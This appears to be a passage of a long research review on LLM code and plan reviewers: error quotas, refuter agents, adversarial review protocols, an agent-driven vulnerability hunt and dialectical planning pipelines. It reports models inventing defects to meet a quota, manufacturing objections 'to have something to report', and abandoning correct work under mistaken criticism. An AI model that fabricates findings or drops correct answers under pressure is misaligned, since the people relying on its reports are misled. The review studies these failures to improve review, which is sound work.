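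The number of defects in real code depends on what counts as a defect. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents audited the code in batches of about six files, with an average of 3.3 of these bugs per batch. A perfect reviewer could often meet a quota of three, but the best agent found only 20.8 percent of the bugs, or about 0.7 per batch.

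The agents also reported many bugs that did not match a maintainer's fix, and a panel of models, checked against a human grader, confirmed 84 percent of these findings. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. A reviewer could therefore meet a quota with valid findings that would go unfixed for years.

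### Telling a model how many errors to expect

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer meets the quota. No published experiment seems to have compared the same reviewer with and without one. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) comes closest. It tested six models on 123 short passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. One prompt asked whether there were any errors. Others stated an exact number of errors, which was either correct, two too high or two too low.

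The two false numbers differed by four. When given the higher number instead of the lower one, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, and tended to report too few errors whatever the prompt.

Yang also compared the reported errors with a human annotator's corrections. The scores below are F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight.

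| Model | No number | Two too few | Two too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.170 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | 0.498 | 0.408 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.559 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.269 | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.398 | 0.299 |

All six models scored better with the low number than with the high one, and four scored worse with the high number than with no number. F0.5 favours short lists, so this does not mean that a low number helps a model find more errors.

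Yang's experiment is only indirect evidence about quotas, because the prompts told the models exactly how many errors a passage contained, whereas a quota requires a reviewer to report a minimum number. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many when the prompt gave no number, and exactly two too many when the prompt overstated the count by two. Stating an exact number therefore shortened its list, but a minimum such as "at least ten" might not. Every passage also contained errors, so the experiment does not show what errors the models would have invented in a passage without any.

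### What fills the quota

Filler comes in four main kinds. The first example below is from Yang's experiment and the others are from BMad Method.

| Kind of filler | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented defect | GPT-4o reported one error in a passage. Told that there were six, it added five unsupported ones, including four spaces that did not exist. | Read the text or run the code |
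| Unstated requirement | The code "should" have a caching layer, although it is already fast enough. | Read the requirements |
| Style remark promoted to a defect | A variable called `usr` should be `user`, with medium severity. | Ask what goes wrong if nobody changes it |
| One problem split into several | A login page has no limit on failed attempts and, as a separate item, no lockout after repeated failures. | Ask whether one repair would deal with both |

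BMad gives the caching and naming complaints as examples of false positives. The login items come from its example of a successful review, but both describe the same weakness, which is that an attacker can keep guessing passwords.

A mechanical check can expose many invented defects, but the other kinds are harder to dismiss because the reviewer's statement may be true. For example, a reviewer may correctly report that the code has no cache, and an author who treats that as a defect will add a cache the code doesn't need.

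Splitting also distorts the measurements. A reviewer that finds one defect and describes it in three ways meets a quota of three with 100 percent precision. Anyone who tests a quota therefore has to merge duplicates before counting. Paina and colleagues used a suitable rule, matching bugs by asking whether fixing the root cause of one would also fix the other.

The kinds of filler a reviewer reports probably depend on the quota, because a reviewer that needs ten reasons will have to include weaker ones than a reviewer that needs one. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models that rejected correct code seldom complained about style, but they needed only one reason to reject it.

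### Other ways to prevent careless approval

BMad is trying to solve a real problem, as Codex's one-sentence dismissals of instruction files showed. Some evidence also suggests that making a reviewer look again can help. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 174 code changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. Each model reviewed the changes once, and also in a loop in which it criticised and revised its own review. The loop raised the share of known defects found by each model by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge. The share of comments that were useful also rose. For GPT-5.2, the strongest single-pass reviewer, the rise in detection was small enough to be due to chance.

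This supports the part of BMad's rule that sends the reviewer back to the work, but not the minimum number. The test also included no sound changes, so it could not show whether a second look leads reviewers to object to sound work. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) suggests that it could. Models judged correct reasoning less accurately when the prompting method made them produce more output for each item. The paper proposes that this happens because every extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly objects to sound work 10 percent of the time, three independent looks would produce at least one false alarm 27 percent of the time. The real increase may be smaller, because Mahmud found that models usually repeat their verdicts.

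Allowing an *explained empty report* still makes the reviewer take a second look but doesn't force it to find a problem. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, requires an executable test for every issue and an explicit statement if there are no issues. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* (2026), an essay that favours using reviewers to attack a piece of work, warns that they sometimes manufacture objections "to have something to report", and recommends telling them that they may say the work survived. The explanation should come before the verdict, because that order produced the largest improvement in Mahmud's tests. A model can still write a convincing explanation without checking anything.

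A list of what was checked makes such an explanation easier to verify. BMad's edge-case reviewer works somewhat like this. It traces every branch and boundary condition in the code and reports only those that the code fails to handle. The code determines how much the reviewer must examine, and the reviewer may find no gaps. If the reviewer also records each branch it traced, a person can recheck a few. However, the checklist critic that rejected valid table entries shows that the list has to suit the task.

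A *cap on findings* makes the reviewer choose which defects to report. If the work has one defect on average, a cap of three would make a perfect reviewer leave out only 2 percent of the defects, while a quota of three would make two-thirds of its report filler. The share left out rises to 22 percent at an average of three defects and 43 percent at five. A cap therefore suits work with few defects, where a quota does the most harm. It doesn't stop a reviewer from approving carelessly, so it needs to be combined with one of the other measures.

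Ranking by severity keeps every finding but lets the reader stop early. In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), a second model gives 8 to 10 points to major bugs and security problems, 3 to 7 to minor concerns and 0 to incorrect issues. This works only if the scores are right, and BMad warns that reviewers may label trivial complaints "high". BMad Method's *Review a Change* therefore sets the severity only after the claimed consequence has been verified.

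Severity ratings can also provide a stopping condition for an automatic loop. Trail of Bits' *Skill Improver* alternates between a reviewer and a repair agent until a review reports no critical or major problems. With a quota, the loop could end only if the reviewer rated every problem it reported just to meet the quota as minor.

A team that wants longer lists can also pay for more reasoning. When Paina and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna from low to its highest setting, the number of findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and recall rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. Precision against the maintainers' fixes barely changed, at 6.5 and 7.1 percent, probably because the extra findings came from extra work rather than padding. The cost rose from $8 to $131.

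### An experiment to test a quota

BMad's workflow file combines an insult to the author, an assumption that problems exist and a minimum of ten issues. A fair test would separate their effects by giving the same model four prompts: ordinary, adversarial, ordinary with a quota of three, and adversarial with a quota of three. A fifth prompt would be adversarial and require the model to list what it checked. Each prompt would need the same reasoning budget, because a quota might help only by making the model work longer.

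The work under review should include sound pieces as well as pieces with one, three and six known defects, preferably real ones. Graders who do not know which prompt produced a report would merge duplicates, count the distinct real defects and sort the rest by kind of filler. An author model would then act on each report, and the researchers would measure how often this damaged sound work. Each group would need about 350 defects to reliably detect a rise in recall from 60 to 70 percent if the groups reviewed different work, and probably fewer if they all reviewed the same work.

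The tools for a smaller version already exist. Tessl's *BMAD METHOD*, a registry listing, includes a BMad skill for comparing two versions of another skill, but shows that nobody has run any evaluation scenarios for BMad's code reviewer. The most important comparison is between the quota and the list of checks. The filler might be worth sorting through if reviewers with a quota found more distinct defects for the same budget. If they found the same defects and only wrote longer reports, a team could drop the quota without losing anything.

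## Checking the objections before anyone acts on them

A refuter tries to disprove the reviewer's objections instead of looking for flaws in the author's work. If it disproves one, the author never has to deal with it. This is useful because language models often abandon correct work when someone criticises it.

### How authors respond to mistaken criticism

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured this with five of Google's Gemini models. In one test, a model judged whether a finished patch met each requirement of its task. A simulated user then complained about the patch without naming a case in which it failed, and the model judged it again. The models reversed 744 (12.2 percent) of 6,074 judgements about requirements that the patches did meet. The rate ranged from 8.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 17.1 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.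 The complaint lowered the models' confidence by roughly the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement.

Bui calls it a false reversal when mistaken criticism makes a model abandon something correct. These reversals were much more common when the models could rewrite the work. Each model received 15 sound drafts of reports or calculations with a mistaken complaint, and 5 flawed drafts with a valid correction. Together the models spoiled 41 of the 75 sound drafts and repaired 24 of the 25 flawed ones, so they mostly followed the criticism, whether or not it was right. Results varied widely by model, from 4.0 Argon, which spoiled none of its sound drafts, to 3.5 Flash, which spoiled all 15.

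In longer coding sessions, mistaken complaints usually led to wasted work. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited its files after 16 of 20 such complaints but broke a working requirement only once.

Those complaints were short and vague, whereas a reviewer agent usually gives reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasons alone. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, without expressing disapproval, and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 percent. On average, a one-sentence argument worked almost as well as a ten-sentence one. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so models that reason before answering may resist better.

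Models can also change correct answers to wrong ones after reading other models' answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) put small models into groups of three. The models answered a question, revised their answers over two rounds after reading each other's answers and reasons, and then voted. More of the changed answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of this is expected, because a group that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose. But discussion also made the groups less accurate than a vote on their first answers in 21 of 30 comparisons (ten groups on three sets of questions). In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40 to 28 percent. On school mathematics problems, however, six of the ten groups improved.

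A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it. An author with a single reviewer is in that position whenever the reviewer objects. Wynn and colleagues also told the models they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

Another option is to make the author less ready to give in to complaints. Bui had the models write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before they read the complaint. They then kept well-supported claims unless a check showed an error, and asked for a failing case if the complaint was vague. With this record, the models reversed 1 of 6,130 correct judgements and spoiled 9 of the 75 sound drafts. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped much less, and the models still spoiled 34 of the drafts.

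A firmer author can also ignore valid objections. In one of Bui's tests, models submitted patches and then received complaints, and a hidden test determined whether each complaint was valid. With the full record, all four models made fewer false reversals. But they also left 42 of 95 valid bug reports without an edit, compared with 25 of 98 when they kept no record. The results were better on exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints, where the average of the success rates on the two kinds of hint rose by 6 to 7 points. Even so, teams that want the author to keep accepting valid objections have a reason to remove mistaken ones before the author reads them.

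### What a refuter gains and loses

A refuter raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the false objections than of the real ones. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of real objections divided by the number of false ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of real objections kept ÷ share of false objections kept)

At its error rates in Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-5.4 would flag about 96 defective modules and 261 sound ones in a batch of 1,000 if one module in ten were defective. If a refuter then dismissed 75 percent of the false objections and, by mistake, 10 percent of the real ones, about 87 real objections and 65 false ones would remain. The odds that an objection is real would rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6. Precision would rise from 27 to 57 percent, while recall would fall from 96 to 87 percent.

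A refuter that dismissed half of the valid objections and half of the false ones would leave precision at 27 percent and halve recall. Telling a refuter to be ruthless therefore has the same weakness as telling a reviewer to be suspicious, because the instruction may change only its threshold and not its ability to tell valid objections from false ones. A refuter also cannot recover a defect that the reviewer missed.

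In one experiment, an adversarial verifier reduced false alarms without lowering recall. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared a team of model "experts" with and without a verifier that checked their claims against the code. The team flagged 119 of 130 harmless samples without the verifier and 78 with it, and precision rose from 52.6 to 62.9 percent. Recall was 100 percent both times. Even with the verifier, the team raised false alarms on 60 percent of the harmless samples.

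How much a refuter lowers recall also depends on what happens when it cannot decide. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a filter that removes a review comment only if evidence in the code change contradicts it. The filter keeps a comment that only looks suspicious, because the reviewer may have seen something that the filter has not. It cannot add comments, and if its answer is unreadable, the system keeps every comment. This design protects recall but lets through any false objection that the filter cannot disprove.

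The opposite rule rejects a finding unless someone confirms it. This suits a person about to report a security flaw to strangers, who will have to spend time on it. It is less suitable for a private code review, where a missed bug may do more harm than an unnecessary comment.

### A reviewer and its critic

In Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill's protocol, the critic identifies which of the reviewer's objections are not real bugs and names real bugs that the reviewer missed.

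Qiu and Gill built the protocol one step at a time, testing each step on 105 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role.

| Method | What happens after the first draft | Agents | Solved, all 105 | Solved, 57 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | The author criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
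| Single-reviewer | A separate reviewer comments and the author edits once | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two-reviewers | Two reviewers comment independently and the author edits once | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | Three reviewers comment independently and a fourth agent weighs their reviews | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | A reviewer and a critic settle on a review before each edit | 3 | 87% | 43 |

One or two ordinary reviewers made no difference to the number of problems solved. Adversarial Review did best, but it led MARS by only about five problems, which could easily be chance. The MARS results in the paper's text, 85 percent and 43 hard problems, don't match its table. The table is probably right, because the text also puts MARS five points above the simpler methods and three hard problems above the single reviewer.

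These scores measure the finished code, not how many false objections the critic removed. To measure that, Qiu and Gill used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). A model compared the agents' comments with the human reviewers' comments and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall. This time Adversarial Review came last with 0.457, behind a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503).

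Qiu and Gill examined two of the poor reviews. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judge considered three of the five resulting comments fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the review omitted the bug.

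They call this *false consensus*, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence. The protocol made this more likely by letting the discussion end as soon as the critic accepted the review. The critic could only agree or disagree, and the instructions didn't require either side to settle a disagreement with evidence.

In the revised version, the critic must choose one of three verdicts, and each determines what the reviewer does next:

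- *Agree.* The reviewer keeps all its objections.
- *Disagree, with evidence.* The critic cites code that contradicts an objection, and the reviewer corrects or drops it.
- *Disagree, with a concern.* The critic doubts an objection but cannot cite code against it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that refutes it and drop the objection.

The critic can no longer remove an objection just by doubting it, nor can the reviewer keep one just by being confident in it. With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

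This evidence is weaker than it looks. Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on the benchmark they then used to score the rules, so the rules may fit those 100 pull requests better than new ones. They also told the single reviewer to cite code, but did not make it confirm or drop its doubtful objections, which might have improved its score too. They report only F1, so the gain could have come from fewer false objections, more real ones or both. A comment also counts as wrong if it raises a valid problem that no human reviewer mentioned.

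A critic can also let through an objection that is reasonable but irrelevant. On 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, the original version of the protocol solved 75.2 percent and an author working alone solved 71.6 percent, but the protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One issue the protocol failed to solve was a request to add an option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the reading function separately. The critic did not dismiss this as outside the request, so the author added a reading function and removed an existing setting. The patch failed the hidden tests, while the author working alone passed them with a smaller patch.

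In another case, the critic corrected the reviewer. Some plotting code was erasing the user's settings, and the reviewer wanted to restore them afterwards. The critic objected that the code should not erase them in the first place. Of the three methods' patches, only the author's passed.

### Refuters with orders to reject

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Abhinav Agarwal describes a more aggressive system. Agarwal used language models for 31 days to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. The refuters had orders to disprove each finding, and only findings that survived moved on.

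The search itself begins with several agents working in parallel. Each looks at a different part of the program and receives different background material, such as a list of past flaws or of recently edited files. An agent that finds a possible defect must also explain why an attacker might not be able to exploit it. The candidate then goes through four stages:

1. **Stage A.** One agent argues that the defect is real while two refuters attack it. The refuters see the claim but not the supporting argument, so that it does not influence them. The candidate survives if neither refuter can disprove it from the code and the advocate can describe a plausible attack.
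2. **Stage B.** Two advocates face three refuters. One refuter receives everything known about the candidate, another only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, a selective summary.
3. **Stage C.** An agent tests the defect on running software. Refuters also challenge its severity score, and they lowered the score in 8 of 9 measured cases.
4. **Stage D.** A model from a different company's family receives a short summary and criticises the finding independently.

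The refuters rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79 percent. In the two later campaigns, which used the finished procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. Stage A removed about 63 percent of the candidates that entered it, and Stage B removed about 42 percent of the rest. Those rates would leave about 37 of the 171 candidates after Stage B, almost exactly the number that survived all four stages, yet Agarwal attributes about five further rejections to Stage D. The totals don't add up exactly because some campaigns added new candidates along the way, and he assigned rejections to stages afterwards.

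How outsiders responded to the candidates that survived review is better evidence of the refuters' accuracy than a high rejection rate, which refuters could also reach by throwing out real flaws. By April 2026, the project had obtained four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws), one of which was still under embargo. Maintainers had also merged eight security-related fixes that did not receive a CVE. Nobody checked all the rejected candidates for real flaws, so the system's recall is unknown.

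It is also unclear which parts of the system helped. Agarwal worked alone, chose the targets and sometimes overruled the agents. He developed the procedure as he went and did not remove one stage at a time to see what changed. He contrasts an early campaign, in which more than 80 agents produced no CVEs, with another in which about 15 produced two, but the campaigns examined different programs.

### An imaginary flaw and a real one

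In the most dramatic failure, all ten agents assigned to review a supposed flaw in OpenSSL confirmed it, including one that used a stronger model to make the final decision, but the flaw did not exist. The supposed attack relied on the software reacting differently to an altered message if the message's padding, filler that follows a fixed pattern, happened to be valid.

They had all assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real decryption key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key. A later integrity check then fails, and the result looks the same as with invalid padding. An agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have had nothing to observe. Agarwal made the test in Stage C mandatory because of this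 failure.

The opposite error occurred with lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. An agent found a calculation that could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. The refuters unanimously rejected the finding and advised against reporting it, because triggering the fault seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes and they saw no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal overruled them. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the flaw more serious, tried other dimensions for the colour table and found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The finding became CVE-2026-41254.

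The refuters' reasoning about the large file may have been sound, but they had not shown that only a large file could trigger the fault. Reviewers looking for reasons to reject a finding can stop at the first convincing one. Agarwal proposes adding an agent to try to confirm any candidate that the refuters unanimously reject, but he has not tested this.

### What unanimous agreement is worth

Agreement among reviewers is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one candidate defect in five is real, and each reviewer endorses 90 percent of the real ones and 30 percent of the false ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a candidate is real from 20 to 43 percent. Ten endorsements would make it almost certain if the reviewers' errors were independent, but the chance would still be 43 percent if they all made the same errors.

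Even occasional shared errors limit how much confidence unanimous agreement can justify. If one false candidate in ten misleads every reviewer, reviewers will unanimously endorse at least a tenth of the false candidates. If only one candidate in five is real, a unanimously endorsed candidate then has at most a 71 percent chance of being real, however many reviewers a team adds.

Language models often make the same errors. *Refute-or-Promote* cites work by Kim, Garg and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60 percent of the time, and that this overlap grows as models become more capable. In the campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong. A stronger model with a fresh context found the mistake.

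Agreement reached after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between agents that worked separately. Qiu and Gill's critic withdrew its objection to a real bug after a confident reply, and the models in the debate study were most likely to abandon correct answers when no other model shared them. An orchestrator (the software that runs the agents) should therefore record each agent's verdict before the agents see one another's. One dissenting agent that cites a line of code may then be more informative than nine that agree.

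Surviving a refuter is also only limited evidence that a claim is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes agents that help with economic theory, warns that when a verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed. If the author and the verifier both accept the same false lemma (an intermediate step in a proof), the claim will pass.

### When a test has to decide

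If an objection predicts something observable, someone should run a test before the author changes working code or anyone reports the problem to outsiders. The test matters most when the agents agree, because then nothing else in the process is likely to expose a shared mistake. Reading code without running it may also produce too many false alarms. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes a set of automatic code checkers that caught 76 percent of buggy programs but also flagged half of the correct ones. Every attempt to lower the false-alarm rate below 50 percent without running tests failed.

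A test that triggers a fault usually confirms the objection, but failing to trigger it may prove little. The OpenSSL test was decisive because the supposed attack required two responses to differ, and they were the same. But no single harmless file could have shown that lcms2 lacked the fault, because another file might still have triggered it. A refuter that fails to trigger a fault should therefore list what it tried, and the objection should remain open if the claim covers cases that nobody has tested. Agents that write tests to break code can try many more of these cases.

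A machine can check whether some claims are true or false. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which agents write proofs that a computer checks. If an agent claims that a statement is false, the system tries to prove the opposite and, in parallel, to build a counterexample, which is a concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions but violates the statement. Either result confirms the agent's claim. If the statement was about a program, the system sends the counterexample to the agent that writes the code, so that agent has a specific case to examine.

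Tests can also be wrong. One wolfSSL test seemed to confirm that the library was leaking secret data, but the test had detected a value it had computed itself. *Theorist Toolbox* describes simulations run with only one random seed, which could confirm a claim by luck. Before accepting such a result, the refuter can run the test on a version known to be sound, where it should find nothing, and repeat any simulation with other seeds.

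Some objections cannot be checked with a test. In the campaign on the C++ standard, several agents from the same model family confirmed a "defect" that the standard's designers had introduced deliberately. The only explanation was in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal. Later reviewers in the system caught the mistake, but running a program could not have shown what the designers intended. For findings about the standard, Agarwal therefore relied on disagreements between compilers or on acceptance by the committee responsible for the standard.

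## Rival plans and their synthesis

A critic can show that a plan has a flaw without showing that any other plan would be better. Dialectical inquiry supplies a rival plan. Several research teams have had language models write a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, but most of their systems leave out parts of the method that Mason used with human planners.

### What a pipeline needs

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of model calls in which later calls receive the output of earlier ones. It carries out dialectical inquiry only if it keeps the main features of Mason's procedure: shared facts, a plan with a list of its assumptions, a counterplan based on the opposite assumptions, and a synthesis. The counterplan must be detailed enough to carry out, and the synthesis must record which assumptions survived, which failed and why. Without that record, readers can't tell whether the synthesis settled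 the disagreement or only merged the two plans' text.

Suppose an online shop has to move its orders database to a new server. The first call gathers the facts. Copying the data takes three hours, during which the shop cannot take orders. The quietest three hours of the week are early on Sunday. The shop took 30 orders in those hours eight weeks ago and 90 last week. Each order earns $50 of profit. The shop could stay open by writing every new order to both databases, but this would take two engineers three weeks and cost $24,000.

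The plan is to close the shop for three hours on a Sunday two weeks from now, copy the data and reopen on the new server. If something goes wrong later, the shop will return to the old database. This assumes that early Sunday is quiet and that the shop can go back at any time.

A second call produces a counterplan that negates both assumptions. It is based on orders arriving at all hours and on the shop being unable to simply return to the old database, because orders taken after the move exist only in the new one. Under this plan, the shop stays open, writes every order to both databases and retires the old one after the two have matched for a week.

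In the debate, the planner and counterplanner both argue from the same sales log, and neither may add facts. The planner argues that 90 orders are few, and the counterplanner answers that orders have tripled in eight weeks.

At $50 an order, closing the shop costs more than writing to both databases only if the closure loses more than 480 orders. If Sunday orders keep tripling every eight weeks, they will reach about 120 in two weeks and 480 in about twelve.

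| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early Sunday is quiet | Survives if the move happens within twelve weeks | In two weeks, closing would lose about $6,000 |
| The shop can return to the old database at any time | Fails | Orders taken after the move would be missing from it |

The final plan closes the shop on the chosen Sunday, then copies new orders back to the old database for a week. Only the copying comes from the counterplan, and it was included because one assumption failed.

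A devil's advocate might have found the same two weaknesses, but the counterplan also included the cost of the alternative to closing the shop. Closing costs a quarter as much. A planner who heard only that Sunday orders were rising fast might have given up on closing without knowing this.

The method can still miss an assumption that nobody lists. If both sides assume the shop must move all its old orders, neither will suggest leaving most of them behind. Two sessions of the same model may well share such an assumption.

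### An antithesis written to order

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) uses the three stages to test models rather than to improve their answers. In its framework, SIEV, one agent answers a question and gives its reasoning. A second agent, normally running the same model, writes the antithesis. The first agent then reads it and updates its answer.

Abbasloo tested 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. All 21 were less accurate on both sets after the synthesis than before it. The table shows the GSM8K results for four of them.

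| Model | First answer correct | Correct after synthesis | Antithesis gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 84.4% | 15.5% |

o3 faced a different answer almost every time and usually kept its own. GPT-5-nano seldom faced one but still lost 10 points, which suggests that it usually gave in when it did.

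Abbasloo takes the losses as a sign of fragile reasoning, but the prompts allow another explanation. The second agent has orders to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it thinks the answer is correct. The first agent receives the challenge as help from another agent and does not know it was ordered. A model that changes its answer may therefore be trusting advice that seems sincere. To separate the two explanations, Abbasloo would have needed a run in which the second agent was free to agree, or one in which the first agent knew about the order.

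The paper tests what happens when a different model writes the antithesis. GPT-5's accuracy after synthesis rose by 5.4 to 14 points, depending on which model wrote it. Even with the best of these models, GPT-5 reached only about 96 percent, slightly below the accuracy of its first answers.

SIEV gives both sides the same question, and the antithesis is usually a rival answer. But the process includes no list of assumptions, and the synthesis is only a revised answer with the reasoning behind it.

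### Rival solutions, rival arguments and rival strategies

Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, come closer to a real counterplan. They tell the model to imagine someone who has noticed a defect in its solution, and to write an opposed solution that corrects it. The same model then lists what the two solutions agree on and what is wrong with each, and writes a third. On reasoning problems, it can repeat this process for up to three rounds.

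This method beat ordinary prompting on most of the tests, which covered mathematics and general knowledge. Abdali and colleagues ran only one ablation (a test that removes or changes one part of a system). They compared two ways of setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found little difference. They did not test the list of defects without the opposed solution, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

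Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), in *DIALECTIC*, apply opposition to a decision whose right answer nobody knows at the time. Their system helps venture capital funds choose start-ups. It first collects facts about a company's business, team, product and market. From this one set of facts, a model writes five arguments for investing and five against. A critic attacks each argument, another agent scores it on 14 criteria, and a third rewrites it. The system keeps the arguments with the highest scores and calculates:

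decision score = total for the arguments in favour − total for the arguments against + threshold

It recommends investing if the result is above zero. The final step therefore sees only scores for how convincing the arguments are.

The researchers tested the system on start-ups that investors had considered in 2021 and counted a company as successful if it later raised a larger round of funding. About 25 percent succeeded. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.242 on the 130 companies in the final test. A random ranking would give about 0.25. Bae and colleagues describe the system's precision as comparable to that of human investors, but those investors had backed only three of the 130 companies.

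The researchers varied the number of arguments and rounds in separate tests. They did not report a version without the arguments against investing, so the results do not show whether those arguments helped. Declining to invest is also a limited counterplan. A more complete one would invest the same money in another company and explain which assumptions make that company a better choice.

In *RocqStar*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) use a debate to plan proofs for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, including proofs that software is correct. One model proposes and defends a plan, and another criticises it. After two rounds, a judge reads the whole exchange, names a winner and writes the final plan. Other agents then try to turn that plan into a proof that Rocq accepts.

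In an ablation on 50 theorems, the system proved 33 with the debate, 28 with a plan written in a single call and 29 with no plan. Kozyrev and colleagues also report that the debate nearly doubled success on complex theorems, but the number proved rose only from 2 to 4 out of 12. They ran each version once, so chance could easily explain both differences.

The method's description matches devil's advocacy with a judge, but in the paper's worked example the judge declares "B's plan" the winner, so both sides seem to have written plans. The example also shows why a second plan can help. The single-call plan treated a theorem as being about grammars, although the theorem came from a project on the behaviour of computer memory. The first step in the debate's plan was to look up the definitions.

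In some ways, the simulated company in *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) comes closest to the full method. Models choose the company's strategy in nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, three departments read the same briefing and each propose two strategies. Each proposal is a chain of claims leading from an expected technical advance to the part of the market the company should own. A "Red Team" attacks the proposals. A chief executive then chooses a direction and records the dissent, what the company will abandon and when it should stop.

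| System | Same facts | Assumptions listed | Complete rival | Records what survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEV | Yes | No | Usually a rival answer | No |
| Hegelian self-reflection | Yes | Defects, not assumptions | Yes | Partly |
| DIALECTIC | Yes | No | No | Only scores |
| RocqStar | Yes | No | In at least one case | No |
| Frontier Autolab | Yes | As a chain of claims | Yes, but not by negation | Partly |

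None of the five negates a list of assumptions and then reports which survived, so their results are evidence about looser kinds of opposition.

### When the first answer is right

If a question has one correct answer and the model has found it, any antithesis with a different answer is wrong. GPT-5 answered 96.8 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly on its first attempt, so if every antithesis had given a different answer, at least 96.8 percent of them would have been wrong. Even if the synthesis corrected every mistaken first answer, accuracy would fall if it abandoned more than 3.3 percent of the correct ones, and models often abandon correct answers under criticism.

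An opposing side that must reject a correct answer is forced into error, so one option is to let it agree. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, does this with questions that require a model to combine several passages of text. In the antithesis step, the model checks whether the first answer is correct and explains why, but does not have to reject it. Candussio reports that the pipeline beat both the models' ordinary answers and prompts that only asked for step-by-step reasoning. Allowing agreement removes the forced error, but it also turns the antithesis into an even-handed review.

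A pipeline that forces an agent to produce an antithesis can tell the synthesiser that the agent was instructed to disagree. The synthesiser then has less reason to treat the disagreement as a sign of error. SIEV's prompts don't include this information, and the effect of adding it would be easy to test.

The objection is weaker for open choices. If early Sunday is quiet, the counterplan for the database rests on a false assumption, but it would still move the data safely, though it would cost more than necessary. Planners also have to choose before they know next month's traffic, so an assumption and its negation can both be reasonable. They can avoid some pointless counterplans by negating only the assumptions that are both important and uncertain. In 1978, Emshoff and Mitroff had people rate assumptions for importance and certainty.

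A mechanical check also limits the damage a misguided objection can do. In RocqStar, such an objection can lead to a worse plan and waste computing time, but it cannot make Rocq accept a false proof.

### Compromise instead of a decision

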